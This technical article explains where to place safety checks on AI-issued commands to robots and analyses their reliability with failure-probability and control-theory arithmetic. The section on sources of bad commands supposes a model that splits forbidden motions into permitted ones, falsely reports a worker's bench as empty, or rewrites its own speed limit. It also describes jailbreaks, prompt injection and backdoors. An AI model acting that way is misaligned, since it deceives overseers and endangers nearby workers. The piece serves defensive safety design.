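# Where to Place Safety Checks on Commands Issued by AI: Model, Software, Gateway, Firmware or Hardware

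## The path from an AI's command to a moving machine

A safety check on a machine is any mechanism that can refuse, alter or stop a command before the machine does harm. Factories, chemical plants and cars have had such checks for decades, and most of them are simple. For example, a switch on a cage door cuts power to the robot inside when the door opens, and a relief valve opens when the pressure passes a limit. The commands used to come from an operator or from a program that an engineer had written. Some now come from AI models, mainly large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text, and often images, to produce text in reply to a request.

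Google DeepMind's robots, for example, use one model to watch the room, talk with people and plan the steps of a task, and a second to turn camera images and instructions into motor control (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). With a later version of the second model, a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported a 96 percent success rate in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), but the company did not disclose the number of trials.

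A command from an AI model passes through several layers of software and electronics before anything moves. This chain, from the model to the motor, valve or brake, is called the control stack. A safety check can sit anywhere in the stack, and its position determines what information it can use to judge a command, how soon it can act, and whether a fault that causes a bad command also makes the check fail.

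### One command in five forms

Suppose an LLM runs a factory cell where a robot arm moves steel brackets from a bin to a tray while a worker stands at a bench 1.5 metres from the arm. The cell is invented, but its parts resemble systems that researchers and companies have built.

The command begins as a sentence, for instance "move the next bracket to tray 4". *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a factory prototype in which the model outputs numbered steps in plain English that tell a transport robot to dock at a storage module, take on a workpiece and undock. A check that reads the sentence along with the conversation and camera images behind it can take into account that the bracket has sharp edges, that the supervisor wants the bin empty by the end of the shift, and that someone is at the bench. Some harms can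 be detected only at this level. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot handing someone a knife, a hazard that a filter on physical limits cannot detect. But the sentence leaves out the path and the speed, so a check that approves it has not approved any particular movement. A robot may also behave differently when a user asks it to "grab" a ball instead of to "pick up" the same ball, according to *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences.

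The next layer is orchestration, the software that runs the model, turns its output into tool calls or plans, and feeds the results back. A tool call is a function name with arguments, such as `move_linear(x=0.42, y=-0.18, z=0.25, speed=0.5)`. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), an LLM drives a simulated six-axis arm through nine such tools. No single tool picks up or places an object, so the model has to combine tools that measure, move the arm, and open or close the gripper. The system refuses any move that the arm cannot make and returns an error code. That check would still allow a move to where the worker's hand is, if the arm can reach that point. The tool call no longer contains the word "bracket" or the reason for the move, but a check in the orchestration layer can still look up both because the same software holds the conversation.

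The call then travels as a network message. Many robots use ROS 2, an open-source framework in which programs exchange typed messages over named channels. A check on the network reads the channel, the message type and the numbers. It can also subscribe to messages from other machines, so it may have information the model lacks, such as that a neighbouring robot is about to enter the same space. However, it may be unable to identify who sent the command. In *Nautilus* (2026), a platform for robot learning, a human operator and an AI policy use the same interface to the robot, and the only difference is which of them makes the call.

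The robot's controller turns the message into a joint trajectory, a timed list of angles for the arm's six joints, typically with a new entry every few milliseconds. The gripper's velocity is v = J(q)·q̇, where q is the six angles, q̇ is the six joint speeds, and J(q), the Jacobian, is a matrix that depends on the arm's posture. The same shoulder speed therefore moves the gripper faster when the arm is stretched out than when it is folded. A check that has all six angles can calculate the gripper's speed, cap it, and keep the arm out of a forbidden zone. It has no data on what the gripper holds, except perhaps a mass that an engineer entered, and none on the worker unless someone has connected a sensor to the controller.

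Finally, the drive at each joint sends current through its motor. Torque is roughly proportional to current, τ = K·i, and the drive typically adjusts i thousands of times a second to keep the joint on course. It measures only that joint's position, speed and torque. If the arm presses against the worker's chest, the drive detects only that the joint needs more current than expected, which a jammed bracket can also cause.

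As a command passes from the model down to the hardware, it loses meaning, while the checks become faster and simpler. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) connected four language models to a wheeled, a four-legged and a humanoid robot. A model turn took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds on average, while carrying the message took from under 1 millisecond to 100 milliseconds. They report that obstacle avoidance and force control need loops faster than 100 milliseconds. A gripper moving at 1 metre per second covers 10 centimetres in that time and up to 2.3 metres in an average model turn, which is more than the distance to the worker. A check that needs a model turn can vet a movement before it starts, but it is too slow to protect someone who steps in halfway. Kim and colleagues base their argument on the same dilemma, that physical filters miss the context and checks that reason about meaning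 cannot act in time to prevent a collision.

Engineers can reduce the trade-off by giving the lower layers more context. They might wire a laser scanner to the controller, or have the orchestration layer attach a label such as "no person present" to each message. The scanner gives the lower check new evidence, but the label only repeats the model's conclusion, so a check that relies on it will be wrong whenever the model is.

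Some systems also have fewer layers where a check can be placed. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a test by the data company Toloka, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra steered a two-arm robot based on images. It succeeded 90 percent of the time on the harder object-selection test, compared with 30 percent for a classical control stack. However, it needed adjustments for its slowness and cost about $5 per episode. When one model goes from images to motion, there may be no plan in words for a check to examine.

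### Five places for a check, and a safe state

The possible places for a check follow the forms of the command fairly closely, although firmware covers both the trajectory and the current.

| Place | What it is | What a check there reads | How an action can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI model itself, through its training and instructions | Sentences, images, the purpose of the task | The model misjudges, or someone talks it round |
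| Orchestration layer | The software that runs the model and makes its tool calls | Tool calls and the conversation behind them | Another program commands the robot directly |
| Gateway | A separate program or device through which commands must pass on their way to tools or machines | Messages, and the state of other machines | The network has a second route |
| Firmware | The software built into the machine's own controller or drive | Angles, speeds, torques | Someone changes a parameter or installs an update |
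| Hardware interlock | A circuit or mechanism that prevents or stops an action without relying on the control software | A door switch, a light beam, a pressure | Someone bridges the contact |

Makers of robot models already put checks in the model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google DeepMind's planning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar feature in an earlier version "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), says not to use the model for safety-critical work. Models also refuse hazardous commands inconsistently. In RoboHarm, a test by the group Robocurve, three AI policies controlling real robot arms were told to perform five hazardous tasks.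 They explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model declining one task, according to Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*.

Plant engineers use the Purdue model, which sorts industrial networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, the supervision of a single line at level 2, site-wide systems at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. LLMs typically run at levels 4 and 5, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in several countries. A command from an LLM there to the arm would cross every level in between.

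Any check that stops a machine must leave it in a safe state, one in which it can do no harm. The machine is often stopped and without power, which for the arm usually means power off and brakes on. But a gripper that needs power to hold will drop the bracket, and if the arm has pinned the worker against the bench, locked brakes keep the worker there. A humanoid that loses power may fall over. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for the moment when a robot loses its authorization to act. Checks low in the stack can produce few such states. An interlock can do little except cut the power, whereas the model could have the arm put the bracket down first.

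### Five criteria

The first criterion for comparing these places is knowledge, which is the information a check has when it evaluates a command. The command's text is only part of that information. Huang and colleagues point out that "move forward" is harmless in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person, so a check that has no information about the surroundings will allow some of the most dangerous commands. Latency is the time between a danger becoming detectable and the check acting, after which the machine still needs time to stop.

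Cost includes equipment, engineering hours and spurious trips, which are shutdowns by a safety function when there was no danger. A check that needlessly stops the line every afternoon is expensive, and it gives the staff a reason to switch it off.

Bypassability is how easily an action can take effect without passing the check, whether by accident, by configuration or on purpose. The software that Cardenas and colleagues built caps the speed in direct movement commands. A robot may also accept commands on other channels, requests for higher-level actions, and changes to its settings, none of which the cap covers. The designers therefore added a list of permitted interfaces and blocked the rest. Even so, when the model sends a navigation goal, the check receives only a destination, and the robot's navigation software sets the speed. Kim and colleagues raise a related objection to relying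 on the model's own training, which is that nothing would then prevent the robot from acting on a bad decision by the model.

A common-mode failure, also called a common-cause failure, is one cause that defeats several checks at once. If glare on the camera hides the worker, the model may plan a path across the bench, and a second model using the same camera may approve it. Shared software can have the same effect. Cardenas and colleagues offer a mode in which one vision model converts each camera frame into a written description that any language model can use. Any check that relied on that description would inherit its mistakes. Independence protects against this. It means that one layer's failure does not make another's more likely. Two checks that run on separate computers from separate suppliers are still not independent if they share a sensor.

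### Where bad commands come from

A bad command can be a simple error, as when the model misreads the scene, gets a coordinate wrong or interprets an instruction oddly. Cardenas and colleagues told four models to "shake and bake", American slang for hurrying up, with the same robot and the same limits. One made the robot rock from side to side and then drive forward, while another made it trace a spiral. A security analyst quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* often gets different outputs from one model given the same prompt. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposed defence for LLM-controlled robots, lists the case of a controller that executes a valid command in an unsafe state, as when a worker leans in after the model last checked the scene. Because these errors are not deliberate, every layer below the model can still be trusted as long as it does not depend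 on the data that misled the model. Even a second check by the same model may help.

In other cases someone has manipulated the input. Huang and colleagues sort the attacks into jailbreaks, which persuade a model to ignore its safety rules; prompt injections, which plant instructions in material the model reads; and backdoors, which an attacker trains into the model and later activates with a phrase or object. A line of text on a bracket's packaging could be a prompt injection. The model's judgement is then unreliable for that command, and a second model that reads the same packaging may be fooled too. A joint-speed limit in firmware has no text input for the attacker to exploit. Training against such attacks helps. On Google DeepMind's own set of several hundred disguised requests, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent and the older Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82 percent, as 凤凰网 reported.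 About one attempt in 200 still got through Gemini 4 Argon, and an attacker can keep trying.

The third possibility is a model that pursues an aim its operators did not intend. This is the hardest case for a check, because a capable model may look for commands that the check will miss, whereas an accidental error gets through only by chance. The model could divide a forbidden movement into permitted ones, falsely report the bench as empty, or write a new value into the parameter that holds the speed limit. A layer remains trustworthy only if the model cannot write to it or influence its sensors. An orchestration layer does not meet this condition if the model can edit its code or settings. Firmware meets it only if its limits are locked against commands from the network. An interlock with its own sensor and wiring meets it most easily, though it protects only against the hazard its designers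 had in mind.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from an assumption, but not whether the assumption holds in a given factory. For example, it can show how much a second check adds if the two checks fail independently, or how far ahead a monitor must look if its model of the machine is accurate. Experiments can test such assumptions and measure how particular models, robots and prompts perform, but they are poor at measuring rare failures. A trial with no failures in 300 attempts is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of about 1 percent, and safety engineers usually need a much lower rate.

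Standards and established architectures reflect what engineers chose after long experience with machine failures, and what regulators and insurers came to accept. They are good evidence that an arrangement is workable but weaker evidence about AI, since most were written for predictable control programs. Accidents prove that a path to harm exists, and a thorough investigation can reveal a shared cause that nobody had listed. Accidents alone don't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the times the same weakness was present and no one got hurt.

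## Reliability theory: what a second check is worth

The value of a second check depends on how often each check misses a dangerous command and how often both miss the same one. Reliability engineers have estimated these figures for decades, mostly for valves, sensors and relays. Their methods also apply to a machine that takes commands from an AI model, although some of their assumptions hold less well there.

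### Failure on demand and the SIL bands

Most safety functions are idle nearly all the time, so engineers rate them by their probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a function fails when it is needed. The reciprocal, 1/PFD, is the risk reduction factor, or how many times rarer the function makes an accident. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the example of a function with a PFD of 0.005, which may fail no more than once in 200 demands. If the danger arises once a year, the accident happens about once in 200 years.

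For simple hardware, the PFD depends on how long a fault stays hidden. Suppose a light curtain beside the worker's bench cuts power to the robot arm through a relay. The relay sticks once in 50 years on average, and a technician tests it every year. A fault then goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the relay is out of action about 1% of the time (0.02 × 0.5), which gives a PFD of 0.01. Testing twice a year would halve that. The formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) also use failure rates and test intervals, along with repair times.

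IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety functions, sorts such functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| SIL | PFD, when demands are rare | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, when demands are frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
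| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The last column applies when demands come about once a year or more often. An AI model that sent a dangerous command every week would put the checks below it in that column, because a check that broke would face a dangerous command long before the next annual test. According to Lundteigen, engineers regard a PFD below 0.00001 as unrealistic for a single function and redesign the system if they seem to need one.

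### Multiplying the layers

One function is often not enough. In layers of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers estimate how often something goes wrong, multiply that frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each layer that could stop it, and compare the result with the rate they will tolerate. The method spread after the Center for Chemical Process Safety published a book on it in 2001, according to the center's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers*.

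Lundteigen applies the method to a tank whose outlet valve closes unexpectedly once a year. An electronic function that shuts the inlet has a PFD of 0.01, and a mechanical relief valve has a PFD of 0.1. The tank therefore exceeds its design pressure 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. A real tank has several possible causes of overpressure, so engineers repeat the multiplication for each cause and add the results. In Lundteigen's fuller example, the total was once in 833 years, against a target of once in 10,000. Adding a function with a PFD of 0.05 reduced it to once in 16,667 years.

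The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. To count as a layer in LOPA, a safeguard must be effective, independent and auditable, according to the consultancy Primatech, and its effectiveness must not depend on the event that started the trouble. That last condition matters a great deal when the trouble starts with an AI model. If the model that ordered a movement also reviews the order, whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. Strict LOPA gives such a review no credit, even if it catches nine bad orders out of ten in tests. (An ordinary control system can earn some credit, but at most a factor of ten.)

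*Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* points out that many plants have partly dependent layers, and that giving them no credit is too pessimistic while treating them as independent may be too optimistic. For such cases, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends fault tree analysis, in which engineers draw all the combinations of failures that lead to the accident. A power supply that feeds two layers then appears as a single item under both, and its failure counts once.

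To provide redundancy, the layers must also guard against the same danger. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions: whether a plan matches what the user wants and the rules allow, whether the robot may act in its current surroundings, and whether the movement is physically safe. It argues that no single layer can certify all three, because the necessary information arrives at different times. If so, a stack with one check of each type has no redundancy. For example, a limit on joint speed does not stop a robot from handing someone a knife, so in a LOPA table for that danger it gets a PFD of 1 and leaves the product unchanged.

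### The beta factor

The usual way to put a number on dependence is the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that it has in common with the others. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, split a failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part with a common cause, βλ. The same split works for probabilities. If n checks each have a PFD of q, the chance that all of them miss is approximately

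βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that the common cause defeats every check at once, and the second is the chance that they all fail for separate reasons.

Suppose that once a year the LLM in the factory cell orders the arm to cross the bench while the worker is there. Each command goes through three checks: an instruction to the model to refuse such movements, a second model in the orchestration layer that reviews tool calls, and a gateway that compares the path with a map of where people are. Each check misses one dangerous command in ten. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same command is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so one dangerous command gets through every 1,000 years on average.

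But all three checks rely on the same camera. Suppose a tenth of each check's misses come from glare or dirt on the lens, so that β = 0.1. The chance that all three miss for this shared reason is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each check also has a 0.09 chance of missing for its own reasons, and the chance that all three do so is 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total is about 0.0107 a year, or one dangerous command in 93 years. That is almost eleven times the rate for independent checks, and the camera accounts for 93 percent of it. A fourth check of the same type would lower the rate only to 0.0101, and adding more could not bring it below 0.01.

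The light curtain has its own sensor and relay and a PFD of 0.01. If it replaces the gateway's check, the system still has three checks. The other two both miss with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09² = 0.0181. Multiplying that by the light curtain's 0.01 gives about 0.00018 missed dangerous commands a year, or one in 5,500 years. This makes the system about 59 times safer than when all three checks used the camera.

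With β = 0.1, the formula shows that adding the second camera-based check cuts the rate from 0.1 to 0.0181, a factor of 5.5 instead of the 10 that independence would give. The shortfall is larger for more reliable checks. If each had a PFD of 0.01, a second one would reduce the risk by a factor of 9 instead of 100. If the two checks are equally reliable, the second can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 1/β, however reliable they are.

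The value of β in practice therefore matters. An industry handbook gave values of 5 to 7 percent, but after reviewing about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, Hauge and colleagues suggested 11 to 20 percent, depending on the equipment. Common-cause events included 23 of the 44 dangerous hidden failures in fire dampers and 68 of the 279 in shutdown valves. They concluded that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. At a β of 0.2, the three camera-based checks would let through 0.0205 commands a year, twice as many as in the example.

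AI checks may share more weaknesses than valves do. In a test reported in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), adding a second AI judge only halved the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 10.5 to 5.2 percent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that ten layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated. The paper compares seven techniques for making AI models safe and tentatively concludes that many of the conditions that cause one to fail also cause others to fail.

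### False stops and the part that acts

Every added check can also stop the machine unnecessarily. If the arm receives 5,000 commands a day and each check wrongly refuses one in 1,000, one check causes five false stops a day and three cause about 15. Engineers can instead require two of the three checks to agree before the arm stops. If the errors are independent, this reduces false stops to about one every two months, but the arm carries out a dangerous command whenever two checks miss it. The rate of dangerous commands carried out rises from 0.001 to 0.028 a year, even before counting failures with a common cause. Designers of industrial protection often accept this trade because their sensors miss far less than one time in ten, but with checks as weak as those in the example, voting loses most of the benefit.

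The part that combines the checks can fail as well. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, calculate the failure probability of a group of voting AI agents as

θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ

where θ_V is the chance that the voter fails and Φ is the chance that too many agents do. However many agents there are, the total can't fall below θ_V. A machine has the same weakness if every check stops it through one contactor, the heavy switch that disconnects the motors. If the contactor welds shut, none of the checks can stop the arm. A contactor with a PFD of 0.001 would raise the rate in the light-curtain example from 0.00018 to about 0.0012 a year, so the designers would need a second contactor to get the full benefit of the light curtain.

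### What layers commonly share

Protection layers that look separate on a diagram often have more in common than their designers intended. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes layers that are "almost" independent, with separate components except for a common supply of compressed air, electricity or cooling water. Hauge and colleagues group the causes of shared failures they found under design, environment, and operation and maintenance. An AI model adds training data and context to these causes. Tunctürk and colleagues warn that even agents built on different models typically share a prompt template and a source of evidence, and that their training data overlaps.

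| What the layers share | How it could defeat several checks in the factory cell |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Someone knocks the camera, and every check that uses it places the worker half a metre from the true position |
| Power | A failing 24-volt supply corrupts the readings of two sensors at once |
| Network | A congested switch delays the stop messages from both the gateway and the orchestration layer |
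| Processor | A computer freezes, along with the planning software and the filter that runs beside it |
| Requirements | The specification gives the arm's reach without the gripper, so the firmware limit and the light curtain are both 20 centimetres out |
| Maintainer | One technician leaves two safety functions in test mode after the same service visit |
| Training data | Neither the planning model nor the reviewing model has learned to recognise a person crouching behind a bin |
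| Context | A false statement that the bench is empty enters the conversation, and both models read it |
| Stopping device | All the checks act through the same contactor or brake |

Buying from different suppliers helps with only some of the rows. A second supplier's controller will have different bugs, but if both suppliers worked from the same specification, it will still carry out any wrong requirement in it. The light curtain is unaffected by problems with the camera, the training data or the context, but a mistake in the requirements or by the technician can still affect it.

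The effect of a small overlap in failures depends on which check it involves. If one in ten of the light curtain's failures came from a cause that also defeated the other two checks, the rate would rise from 0.00018 to about 0.0012 a year, more than six times as high. The most reliable layer therefore deserves the most effort to keep it separate, because any failure it shares with the others removes the best protection along with the weaker ones.

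### Where the numbers become unreliable

PFD calculations describe hardware that wears out and breaks at a roughly steady rate. A relay's failure rate comes from records of thousands of relays, and testing and repairing a relay makes it as good as before. Design errors instead cause failures under specific conditions. If the specification put the light curtain 20 centimetres too close to the arm, the curtain will react too late whenever, and only when, someone reaches in quickly. The annual test won't reveal the mistake if the technician tests against the same specification.

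This problem is worse for an AI check, because most of its misses come from misinterpreting a situation rather than from a broken part. Its PFD is an average over the situations it meets. If a reviewing model misses 1 percent of dangerous commands in good light and 50 percent at dusk, its PFD is about 0.06 when a tenth of the commands come at dusk, but rises to 0.5 if the factory moves to an evening shift. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore tie every reliability figure to an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of demand occurs, and give a range instead of one number. The frequency of dangerous commands can also change, so an estimate of once a year may be fair for one version of the planning model and badly wrong after an update.

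Lundteigen explains that IEC 61508 adds architectural rules as "brake pads" in case engineers use failure rates that are too optimistic. Under the standard's usual route, a complex device can't serve alone in a safety function if fewer than 60 percent of its failures are harmless or detected, however low its calculated PFD. The standard also sets requirements for software, procedures and tools that get stricter at higher SILs, because the PFD leaves out some types of failure. The current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions, partly because a trained model has no explicit specification to verify it against. The reviewing model in the example therefore can't qualify for a SIL, and its 10 percent miss rate is a measurement or a guess.

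A calculation can also leave out the event that matters. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes the September 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in which an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow of helium was substantially greater than in the maximum credible incident defined by an earlier risk analysis. More precise failure rates for the components would not have corrected the assumption about how large an incident could be.

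The method is hardest to apply to deliberate action, because an attacker chooses the commands. If one attempt in 200 gets past a model's defences and attempts are independent, the attacker has an even chance of success within 138 attempts. An attacker who learns what the checks look for needs fewer. Yang's joint miss rates come from a fixed set of actions, and Yang warns that low rates don't protect against an attack aimed at the actions both layers miss. The same applies to an AI model that pursues its own aim and can observe which of its commands get through.

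### Why the arithmetic is still useful

Engineers rarely need the absolute figure. They need to choose between designs, and a comparison can be right even when the inputs contain large errors. In the example, the light curtain's PFD of 0.01 could be far too optimistic. If it were really 0.1, the same as the gateway check it replaced, the rate would be 0.0018 a year, still only a sixth of the 0.0107 for the three camera-based checks. The light curtain would have to miss 59 percent of dangerous commands before it became the worse choice. An error in β does not change the order either. The design with the light curtain has the lower rate at every value of β, by a factor of 10 when β is 0 and 100 when β is 1.

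This argument is sound for accidental failures, but the ranking holds only for the hazard in question. The light curtain gives no protection against the knife (its PFD is 1) if the worker is supposed to be within reach of the arm. Replacing the gateway check would then raise the rate from 0.0107 to 0.0181, assuming the gateway check could recognise the hazard. This is why each LOPA scenario covers one cause and one consequence.

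Sometimes there is too little evidence even to rank the options. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read hazard classifications from pages on nine chemicals, ten times each, and combined their answers by majority vote. Repeated runs on the same page are not independent, so they counted each chemical as one case. The ranges for the vote and for the best single model then overlapped, and they could not tell which was more reliable. The difference in the factory cell is large enough to hold despite such uncertainty, but the difference between two reviewing models with similar miss rates may not be.

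Engineers can use the same arithmetic to stress-test a design against deliberate action, without estimating how likely an attack is. They assign a PFD of 1 to every layer that the attacker or the model can influence, then calculate how much protection remains. If those layers include all three camera-based checks, every attempt succeeds. If the light curtain is out of reach, a single attempt succeeds only when the relay is stuck, which is 1 percent of the time. Repeated attempts gain little, because they cannot make the relay stick. Even if a model tried every day, its first success would take about 50 years on average, and each failed attempt would stop the arm in front of the staff.

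## Control theory: simple checkers and the time they have to act

A check can recognise a dangerous command and still fail because the machine can no longer stop. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines by feedback, describes the states from which a machine can still recover. Under some conditions, engineers can use it to prove that a simple checker will keep the machine within those states, whatever a complex controller commands.

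### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They can use the fast one safely if a small verified component stops it from adding, deleting or changing items and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. This guarantees a correct result with any fast program, or even with a person sorting by hand in its place.

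Machines are harder, because a checker often can't determine whether a command is correct. In Sha's Simplex architecture, it only needs to determine whether the machine could still recover afterwards. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simple controller that engineers can verify stands by to keep it safe. A switch checks where the next command might lead, and if the simple controller might be unable to recover from there, the switch gives it control at once. In the factory cell, the LLM and its planning software would be the complex controller, and the simple one could be a short program that brakes the arm to a stop.

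The system has to switch to the simple controller well before the machine reaches a limit. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's lecture slides on an earlier paper by Sha, compares switching at the limit to braking just before a car hits a wall. The correct boundary for switching encloses only the recoverable region, the states from which the simple controller can stop the machine without breaking a limit.

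The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary one can fly it stably.

Sha uses a simple model to argue against the alternative of building three complex controllers and letting them vote. In the model, a program's reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort put into it. With C = 1 and E = 10, one program has a reliability of 0.90. If three teams each get a third of the effort, their programs each have a reliability of 0.74, and a majority vote has a reliability of only 0.83, even if their errors are independent. A program a tenth as complex reaches 0.90 with a tenth of the effort. The formula is an assumption,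 but it explains why Simplex concentrates verification on one small component.

### Why the guarantee does not depend on the AI

The safety proof for a Simplex system depends on the switch, the simple controller and the plant model, which is the engineers' mathematical description of how the machine responds to commands. The proof assumes nothing about the complex controller, here the LLM, so if those three parts are correct, the system stays safe whatever the LLM outputs. Sha applies the same reasoning to people, such as a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine. The patient is a controller that can't be verified, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

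This makes the design attractive for AI models, which change often and which nobody can fully verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as the basis for protecting learning-enabled systems while they run. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for the advice that LLMs give in industrial plants, borrows the principle that an independent evaluator decides on what the model proposes.

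But the guarantee holds only if faults in the complex software can't corrupt the switch or the simple controller, and both run on time. These conditions are hard to meet on a shared computer. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues point out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009) that even a formally verified check in the application is vulnerable to errors in the operating system, the middleware and the microprocessor. Their solution combines hardware and software. Sha's group also worked on putting the simple controller in an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, where operating-system faults can't reach it.

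AI models add another difficulty because they can try again after a refusal. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a check that tests each proposed action and wrongly approves 5 percent of the dangerous ones. If the errors are independent and every proposal is dangerous, the probability that at least one gets through within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Within 50 attempts, it is 92 percent. This can happen without any bad intent from the model, since many planners routinely retry.

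Their remedy is to first calculate the full set of actions judged safe in the current state, and then allow only actions in that set. The relevant error rate is then the chance that the set contains any dangerous action, and making more proposals at the same moment does not raise it. Wan and colleagues prove that a limit on dangerous approvals can hold for every possible model only if the check controls this error rate. The model must also have no other route to the motors, and its statements must not loosen the check. For example, a rule that skipped the calculation whenever the model reported high confidence would let the model bypass the check.

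### The deadline for a check

For a machine that only has to stop, the recoverable region follows from school physics. Suppose the arm moves at speed v and a time t passes between the moment a danger becomes detectable and the moment the brakes engage. The arm covers a distance vt in that time. If it then slows at a constant rate a, it stops after v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The total distance is

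d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 1 metre per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.1 metres. The rest of the stopping distance depends on how long the check takes.

| Time before braking starts | Distance covered before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 0.5 cm | 10.5 cm |
| 10 milliseconds | 1 cm | 11 cm |
| 100 milliseconds | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.2 seconds | 120 cm | 130 cm |

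The time in the first row is realistic for dedicated electronics. The prototype in *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* detects a failed control unit, activates a fallback on a second unit and restores the internal state within 5 milliseconds. The time in the last row is about as long as one LLM call and slightly shorter than the average turn times in the ROSClaw tests.

Rearranging the formula gives the deadline, t ≤ d/v − v/(2a). If someone reaches in 30 centimetres ahead of the gripper, the check has 0.2 seconds, a sixth of the model call. The designers could slow the arm instead. To stop within 30 centimetres, an arm that relies on the 1.2-second call would have to stay below 0.25 metres per second, whereas a 10-millisecond check would allow almost 1.7. (All of these figures assume that the person stands still. A real separation distance also has to allow for the person's own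 movement.)

The formula also assumes that the arm does not speed up while the check is running, but a bad command could make it do so. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) addresses this problem for a car that a black-box AI drives to a stopping point at the roadside. The car must always have at least v²/(2b) of road left, where v is its speed and b is its comfortable braking rate. The switch checks this condition two control cycles ahead, on the assumption that the AI will accelerate as hard as the car can. It checks two cycles because the AI still drives during the current one and would also drive during the next if the switch did nothing.

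With 10-millisecond cycles and a maximum acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the rule raises the arm's stopping distance from 10 centimetres to about 14. With a delay of 1.2 seconds, the arm could in theory reach 7 metres per second and need 9.7 metres to stop. A firmware speed limit of 1 metre per second would cut this distance to 1.3 metres. Designers therefore need a fast, simple limit below a slow check even to work out how much time the check has.

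### Checks before a movement and during it

None of this applies to a check that finishes before the arm starts moving. It can take 1.2 seconds, or a minute if it has to ask the supervisor, and the only drawback is the delay. At 5,000 commands a day, a 1.2-second check adds 100 minutes of waiting, unless the model reviews the next movement while the arm carries out the current one.

A check before the movement can also look at the whole plan. *GARV* (2026) describes a verifier that takes a robot's high-level plan, a map of possible routes and a safety rule, and returns either a certificate or a route that would break the rule. The certificate holds only as long as the map is accurate. The bracket's sharp edges and the tray's position won't change in the next ten seconds, but the worker's position might. An advance check is enough for facts that will stay true until the movement ends. Anything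 that can change sooner also needs a check during the movement that meets the deadline.

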